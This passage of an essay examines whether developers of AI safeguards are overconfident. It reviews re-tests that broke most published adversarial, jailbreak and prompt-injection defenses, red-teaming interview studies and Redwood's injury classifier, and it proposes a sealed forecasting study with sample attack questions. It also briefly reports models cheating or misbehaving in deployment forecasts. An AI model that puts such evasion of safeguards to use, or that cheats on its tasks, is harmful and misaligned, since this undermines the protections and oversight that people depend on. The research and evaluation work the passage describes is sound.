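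But the table doesn't describe all the re-tests. The 2017 study of detectors and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which chose their targets by fixed rules, together defeated 17 of 19 defenses. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 67% to 99%, but even 67% would mean that most such defenses were breakable. Selection is a bigger problem for the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, because Carlini, one of the team, wrote that they chose ones that "looked interesting".

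### Publication, memory and hindsight

Unpublished failures can distort the record further. If the attackers in the example published all 45 successes but only one of their five failures, readers would see a success rate of 98%. Nobody knows how many failed attacks on defenses go unreported. Some failures are published, such as the image jailbreaks that did not transfer between models.

Surprises are also easier to remember than results that went as expected. If a well-calibrated researcher gives each of 200 possible results a 5% chance, about ten of them will happen. A researcher who writes about only those ten will seem constantly wrong to readers. Even well-calibrated researchers should sometimes be surprised, so a list of surprising attacks can't show overconfidence without a count of the predictions that came true.

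Hindsight can make the same result look obvious or shocking. Many-shot jailbreaking seems obvious given what researchers knew about in-context learning, but shocking given that attacks with eight examples almost always failed. Both starting points are accurate, but people choose between them after seeing the result. Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, notes in *Overconfidence* that people often blame failures on overconfidence that was "rarely assessed before the fact". The forecasts about safeguards that people recorded in advance are too few and too varied to settle whether researchers are overconfident.

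### What a published figure says about belief

A reported attack success rate doesn't show how likely its authors thought the defense was to be broken. Some people who work on attacks expect safeguards to fail. One of the 22 red-teaming practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) said, "There's always going to be novel exploits". A developer with this view could publish a low attack success rate and not be surprised when the defense failed.

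Such a developer might still make strong claims, because reviewers want them. Carlini wrote in 2020 that leading conferences seemed to accept a defense only if its paper claimed that it worked under all threat models, preferably with very high accuracy. He thought reviewers were rejecting good papers that made narrower claims. But he did not think that developers set out to test their defenses badly, and their long arguments that they were not hiding the gradient look sincere. Many developers therefore probably believed their inflated claims.

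### Developers test their own defenses

Carlini attributes the inflated claims partly to incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to attack it seriously, because a successful attack would leave them with nothing to publish. This can happen without dishonesty, since good attacks take time and a developer with a deadline can find more rewarding ways to spend it.

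Companies can create similar pressure. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, when a serious finding would mean expensive changes. One, whose project had six junior red-teamers facing seventeen senior engineers, said that on the fifth day of a test the boss "subtly hinted" that the defending team should win.

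A boss who asks for a particular result may know that the system is weak, while the people who later read that it passed become overconfident.

Working closely with the defenders can also narrow a red team's ideas. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained look for flaws that follow from its training, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". Another said a manager had told them to avoid any strategy already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. The image re-tests suggest that this is a bad assumption, since familiar methods often worked. The interviews show how these pressures work but not how common they are. More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience of red-teaming.

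### Weak attacks that look like strong ones

A developer can also try hard to break a defense and fail because the attack was poor. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini compares blocking known attacks to blocking a simple code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. If the defender blocks one shift, the attacker uses another. If the defender blocks all 26, the attacker can rearrange the alphabet in some other way, so the defender can keep passing tests without becoming any safer.

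Weak tests persist partly because researchers want comparable results. Ten of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' 22 interviewees reused existing datasets, and one said this allowed a fair comparison with earlier papers. Two complained that many of the prompts in these datasets were near-duplicates. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single requests, although some jailbreaks work by spreading a request over several turns.

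Status may also affect which attacks researchers work on. One interviewee disliked rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". If machine-learning researchers generally feel this way, they will put too little effort into a kind of attack that often works.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the makeup of a red team, its instructions and the number of rounds can all change what it finds, and teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. A team's failure to find bugs may therefore reflect its own limits more than the strength of the safeguard.

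### Redwood Research's second look

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is a rare example of a developer publicly correcting its own account. Redwood trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors, helped by software that suggested wording changes, searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and Redwood added these examples to the training data. In May 2022, it reported that this had made the classifier more robust. Contractors using the software now needed 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13.

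Four months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the first account "too positive" and expressed regret for the misleading impression. Redwood had hoped for a classifier with no failures that it could find, but random samples still turned up failures. After publishing the paper, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the software to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

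Redwood suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had found simple tricks and repeated them, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the software. The team had also asked for passages that the classifier would rate as harmless as possible. These mostly described borderline injuries, so the training data included few of the most blatant ones.

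The doubling from 13 to 26 minutes was a real measurement, but Redwood's researchers later judged that they had overestimated its significance. Without a probability from before the project, we can't tell whether they were also overprecise. Redwood avoided the opposite mistake of declaring the method hopeless, because flaws in its training process could explain the weak results.

### Publication rewards high numbers

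Even if most developers test carefully, publication can favour the few who don't. Suppose 75 teams submit defenses to a conference. Seventy test theirs well and report about 50% robust accuracy, while five use a weak attack and report 80%. If reviewers accept the ten defenses with the highest figures, half of those published will do far worse when re-tested, although only 7% of the teams used a weak attack.

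There were too few reviewers with the expertise to catch the weak tests. Carlini estimated that ICLR and two other leading conferences had each recently received 50 to 100 papers on defenses. With that many, some would reach only reviewers who had no experience attacking defenses, and a few papers with broken defenses would be accepted by luck.

### An attacker needs only one success

Defenders have a harder job than their test results suggest, because attackers can try more than once. A good adversarially trained image classifier might have 70% accuracy under attack. Carlini said in the interview that to an attacker this means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

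The same arithmetic applies to methods of attack. Suppose a developer thinks of 20 methods and correctly gives the defense a 95% chance of resisting each one. If the results are independent, the chance that it resists all 20 is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A developer who doesn't multiply the probabilities could therefore be overconfident about the defense despite being well calibrated about each attack. In practice, related attacks tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that the defense holds, but attackers also think of methods that weren't on the list, which lowers it.

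### What industry practitioners expect

People who build ordinary products with machine learning often have no clear expectation about attacks. Those who have never considered an attack are unprepared, but they haven't made a forecast that could be overconfident. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine-learning models, and almost none had tested a model against such attacks before release. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) found that practitioners at 28 organisations lacked the tools to protect their systems or detect attacks.

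Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found more definite views in 15 interviews at European start-ups. Nine participants believed they already had techniques that worked as defenses, and seven doubted that anyone had the motive or ability to attack them. One said that poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, was "not really a concern" because the company had not seen much of it.

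Doubting that anyone will attack is different from expecting an attack to fail. These practitioners may have been right that few people wanted to fool their models, even if the models were easy to fool. Another participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had already seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit fraud.

Security experience seems to affect how worried people are. In a survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how people perceived threats. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reported that concern was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning. That survey had only 12 participants, and the p-values for education fell just on either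 side of the usual significance cutoff (0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning), so the contrast may be due to chance. None of these studies compared people's expectations with the results of attacks, so they don't show whether people who worry more are better calibrated.

### Fast and slow feedback

Experts can learn to be well calibrated if they make many forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters are the usual example, although the rain forecasts that Brier published in 1950 were far too confident when they gave rain a high probability. Political experts often wait years to learn the outcome, and research has generally found them overconfident.

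Fast feedback alone doesn't prevent overconfidence. Professional golfers see the result of every putt within seconds, yet according to Collins's *Overconfident about overconfidence*, they typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, when the average is closer to 55%. Unlike weather forecasters, golfers don't have to state a probability in advance, and nobody scores them on it, so their misjudgments are much easier to overlook.

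People who attack image defenses get feedback quickly. Carlini broke one defense in an hour or two. The developer of a defense has to wait for someone else to attack it, which may take months or never happen. Researchers had written more than 200 papers on defenses when Carlini wrote his recommendations, and the three bulk re-tests together covered only 32 defenses. Many developers may therefore never have learned whether their defense could withstand an attack.

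Attackers also get slow feedback on some questions, such as whether the field is improving. Before the 2020 re-test, Carlini expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved over the previous two years. After breaking all thirteen, he wrote that he didn't know whether they had.

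## How researchers' calibration could be measured and improved

To find out whether researchers are overconfident, someone would have to ask them how likely attacks on a set of defenses are to succeed, then have an independent team try the attacks and count how many work. Social scientists have run similar forecasting studies on their own experiments for years, so much of the method already exists.

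### Collecting forecasts before a re-test

The organizers would list every defense published at certain conferences in a given year with working code and a robustness figure. They would draw from the list at random, so that attackers couldn't pick the defenses that look easiest to break, and would publish every result, including failed attacks.

They would also need a rule for choosing which of a paper's claims to test, and could adapt one from replication projects, which repeat published experiments on new participants. One such project in economics, described in *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), took the most central finding in each paper. When several findings qualified, it applied two tie-breaking rules and then chose at random among any that were left.

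Five groups would forecast each result: the defense's developers, professional attackers, uninvolved researchers, general forecasters and language models. All five would see the same paper, code and description of the attackers' budget. The developers would also forecast attacks on other teams' defenses. If they gave attacks a 20% chance of success against their own defenses and an 80% chance against others', but attacks succeeded equally often against both, that would be direct evidence that they wrongly believed their defenses were better than their peers'.

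An outside registrar would keep the forecasts sealed until the attacks ended. OpenAI did something similar for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Its researchers froze their forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways before they looked at the real data, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They had also registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

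The data did not support that hypothesis. The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall, and one form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were better in 8. Without a registered hypothesis, researchers might have reported this subset as the main result.

A study of forecasts about defenses needs a simple baseline, such as using the failure rate from earlier re-tests as the forecast for every defense. Experts who can't beat this baseline may know a lot about each defense, but that knowledge isn't improving their forecasts.

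### Two sample questions

One question could cover a defense against prompt injection:

> Two attackers will have the defense's code and weights, 100 hours of working time between them and $5,000 of computing. Will they submit an attack that makes the protected agent carry out a planted command in at least 100 of 200 tasks they have not seen?

The answer is yes if the organisers run the attack once and an automatic check of the agent's actions finds at least 100 successes. It is no if the attackers use up either budget first. The organisers cancel the question if they can't reproduce the developers' figure to within five percentage points before the attack starts.

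Another could cover a defense against jailbreaks, with a deadline:

> Attackers will get ordinary chat access on 1 March 2027. By the end of 14 March (UTC), will they submit one jailbreak that gets useful answers to at least 54 of 72 harmful requests?

An answer is useful if at least two of three graders find that it has half or more of the correct detail in an answer from the same model without safeguards. The graders don't know which model wrote which answer. An attack that uses a different trick for each request doesn't count.

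Forecasters would answer each question for several success rates and time limits, such as 10%, 50% and 90% success after 10 hours and after 100 hours. This would distinguish those who expect a defense to fail quickly from those who expect it to fail only eventually.

The organisers should settle forecasting questions with their own tests, because company reports can be unreliable for this purpose. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, was 62%, but the result was 82%. Many had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores. Another question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped the category.

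### How many defenses the study would need

Suppose a group gives attacks a 20% chance of success on average, and the attacks break 80% of the defenses. A few cases are enough to detect an error that large. With six independent defenses, the organisers could reject the forecast if the attacks broke at least four. That would happen 1.7% of the time if the true rate were 20%, and 90% of the time if it were 80%.

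Because related defenses tend to fall together, the study would need more of them. A standard correction gives the number of independent defenses that a sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of defenses, m is the number in each family of similar designs, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every defense in a family has the same result. With families of four and a ρ of 0.5, the study would need 15 defenses instead of six.

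The table shows how many defenses are needed for at most a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate forecast and at least a 90% chance of detecting the error.

| Average forecast | Share actually broken | Independent defenses | Families of four, ρ = 0.5 | Families of four, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| 40% | 80% | 13 | 33 | 52 |
| 60% | 80% | about 45 | about 113 | about 180 |

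Nobody knows the true value of ρ, and the correction is rough when there are only a few families, so a cautious minimum is 24 defenses from at least six families. That sample would show whether authors are badly overconfident, but not whether attackers who say 60% should have said 80%. The twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues re-tested fall into four families of about three. With a ρ of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as six independent defenses. Nobody recorded forecasts for them, but even if someone had, this would be barely enough evidence to refute a forecast of 20%.

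The Brier score can be split into parts that show what kind of mistake a group made:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + calibration error − discrimination

where b is the share of defenses that fall. If a group says 20% every time and 80% fall, b(1 − b) is 0.16, the calibration error is (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.36, and discrimination is zero, for a score of 0.52. Correcting the calibration alone would reduce the score to 0.16. Any further improvement would have to come from telling strong defenses from weak ones.

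### Forecasts of social-science experiments

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 methods of paying or motivating people would affect effort on a task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or more experience of the setting were no more accurate than the others. As a group, the experts made more accurate forecasts than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the 15 methods.

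A study of defenses should therefore average the forecasts within each group and shouldn't assume the best-known attacker will forecast best. Professional attackers may still have an advantage these academics lacked, since FAR.AI's red-teamer was very good at picking the stronger jailbreaks.

Replication markets are a closer precedent because participants predict whether a published claim will survive an independent test. They trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.70 roughly means a 70% chance. The organisers later exchange the tokens for money.

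Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. If a price of at least 0.50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. The average price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated, so the traders put too much trust in published results. Most of their mistakes were predicting success for findings that failed to replicate. *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021), *Replicationindex.com*'s analysis of the same markets, counts 28 correct out of 31 predicted failures, but only 47 out of 72 predicted successes.

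An accuracy of 73% is useful when about half of the claims fail. It would be poor for defenses like the image classifiers in the three bulk re-tests, where always predicting "broken" would have been right 94% of the time. Forecasters can add much less information when nearly everything fails, so the study might need to include some defenses with a better record to measure how well forecasters can tell which defenses will hold.

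A failed replication can also mean that the new experiment was too small, just as a failed attack can mean that the attackers gave up too soon. One of the four projects therefore collected more data whenever the first attempt failed. Organisers of a re-test could similarly give a second team more time with each defense that the first team fails to break.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time about whether findings would replicate, while none of three automated methods worked consistently.

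The Center for Open Science also ran a public competition for automated forecasts. No team beat a constant 50% forecast in the first round, every team did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third. The third-round forecasts still separated strong claims from weak ones fairly well, but their calibration was worse. The replication rate had fallen from 55% to 46%, and the teams may have relied too much on the earlier rate. The organisers cautioned against strong conclusions because that round had only 41 claims.

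### Language models as forecasters of AI research

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas would work better. One of its examples compares two jailbreak methods by attack success rate. Leading models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

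It was right on 29 of 45 pairs about language models (64.4%), while the majority vote of five human experts was right on 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than an attacker would spend studying a defense.

More recent models can predict some experiments without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results. All five models underestimated the large changes. A model that did the same with attacks would underestimate the largest drops in robustness. The models were no more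 optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

Models may also be good at choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts to reach the same score, although the uncertainty was wide. As with FAR.AI's red-teamer, choosing well doesn't show that the model is well calibrated.

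The test closest to predicting attacks on safeguards gave worse results. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would make a failing such as deception more common. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. Leading models were close to chance when simply asked for a probability.

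Chen and colleagues did much better by dividing the task. A language model read the dataset and rated how strongly and broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula, fitted to earlier results, then combined these ratings with how often the failing had appeared in other tests and how often the model already showed it. The Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for a constant forecast of 22%, the approximate share of answers that were yes.

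When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four pieces of information and combined them itself, it ranked the cases almost as well as the fitted formula did, but its score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's. The formula's main benefit was therefore better calibration.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving a model records of earlier experiments can improve its ranking of new ones more than switching to a different model does. In a study of defenses, both the language models and the people should therefore get the full record of earlier re-tests.

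Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain how tests on past events can make models look better than they are:

- The model may already know the answer. Search engines return pages written after the date they are supposed to stop at, and a model's training data may run past its stated cutoff.
- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. If a test in 2026 includes only settled questions, the answer to "Will anyone break this defense before 2030?" must be yes.
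- The model may copy human forecasts that it finds online.
- A forecaster can gamble on something that affects many questions at once. A model that gives every attack a 99% chance will top the ranking if the attackers are good and do terribly if they aren't.

Sealed forecasts of future attacks avoid the first two problems, and keeping the human forecasts private avoids the third. To discourage gambling, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. For defenses, that could mean re-testing several times with different attackers.

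They also warn against judging forecasters by calibration alone. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. One who gives five front-runners, including the winner, 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each is less well calibrated but makes a more useful forecast.

### Improvements with some evidence behind them

Short training improves forecasting accuracy, at least in geopolitics. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four yearly tournaments. Mellers et al. found that working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together also improved calibration and discrimination.

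A 10% improvement would not fix gross overconfidence. It would lower the score of 0.52 in the earlier example to 0.47, while a forecaster who knew the true failure rate would score 0.16.

That makes base rates look like the more promising remedy. A researcher would start from the failure rate of similar defenses (the reference class) and adjust it only for specific reasons. The record of re-tests strongly supports this approach, though only in retrospect. The forecasting tournaments provide less support than one might expect. According to Jason Collins's *Better forecasting*, a group trained in reference classes and base rates improved by about 10%, but so did a group trained to think through scenarios.

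People can also disagree about the reference class. The developer of a new kind of defense will say that the old failures don't apply, which would be partly right for plan-then-execute agents. A base rate can also go out of date, as may have happened in the third round of the replication competition.

Staking money on predictions has a mixed record. In the pooled replication projects, markets were right 73% of the time, and surveys of the same people were right 66% of the time. But the money may not have caused the difference. Participants took the survey first, so they had more time to think before trading, and they could also learn from each other through market prices. In the 2026 results, a method based on structured group discussion did about as well as a market.

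### Improvements that remain proposals

Outside testing before publication would give developers the feedback they now often lack. A conference could require every defense paper to include an attack by people who didn't build the defense, and ask the developers beforehand how likely the attack is to succeed. Re-tests have found many inflated claims, so this should make them less common. There seems to be no controlled test of whether it would also make developers better forecasters.

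Bounties can put a price on breaking a defense. The developer offers a reward and raises it until someone claims it. A rational attacker will try only if

p · B > c

where p is the chance of success, B is the reward and c is the cost of trying. If an attempt takes 100 hours and the attacker values an hour at $100, a $15,000 bounty is worth pursuing only if the chance of success is above 67%. An unclaimed bounty may therefore mean that the defense is strong, or just that the reward is too small. For the 4,720 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's 2025 bounty, a single $15,000 prize would have come to about $3 an hour.

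A bounty also measures something different from FAR.AI's cost estimates because it depends on what attackers could earn elsewhere. Criminals may pay more for a working attack than the developer does, and some people attack systems for fun or reputation.

Defense authors could also bet money on their claims. An author who gives attacks a 5% chance of success should be willing to risk $950 to win $50 if the defense survives. Few academics could afford large bets, and those who refused might dislike gambling rather than doubt their defense. A cheaper option would be to publish each author's Brier score over several papers, so that overconfidence would slightly hurt their reputations.

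### Objections

Publishing a list of deployed products that experts expect attackers to break would help criminals choose targets, and publishing the details of a successful attack would help them more. Forecasting attacks on research defenses with public code avoids most of this risk, but those defenses may not resemble the layered safeguards that companies use. For deployed systems, the registrar could publish the forecasts and results after the developer has fixed the weakness, though this would delay the feedback that forecasters need to improve.

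Forecasts can also change how hard people attack. Attackers who learn that experts give them a 5% chance may stop early, or work harder for the recognition. Keeping the forecasts secret until the attacks are over and fixing the number of hours attackers spend prevents most of this. A prediction market can't keep its forecasts secret, because traders have to see the price. An attacker could buy cheap contracts that pay if the defense fails and then work harder to break it, so attackers would have to stay out of the market.

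The hardest constraint may be the number of experts. Attacking 24 defenses for 100 hours each would take 2,400 hours, or six weeks of full-time work for ten people. Few people have the skill to do this, and those attacking a defense shouldn't also forecast the result. The organisers could split the experts into two teams, with each attacking half of the defenses and forecasting the results for the other half.

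Automated attacks could save some of that time, since the search Nasr and colleagues used did about as well as a strong individual. Experts would then need to attack only the defenses that survived it. But if most defenses fell to the automated search, the organisers would learn little about how well people predict attacks by other people, and would need to ask separate questions about each kind of attacker.
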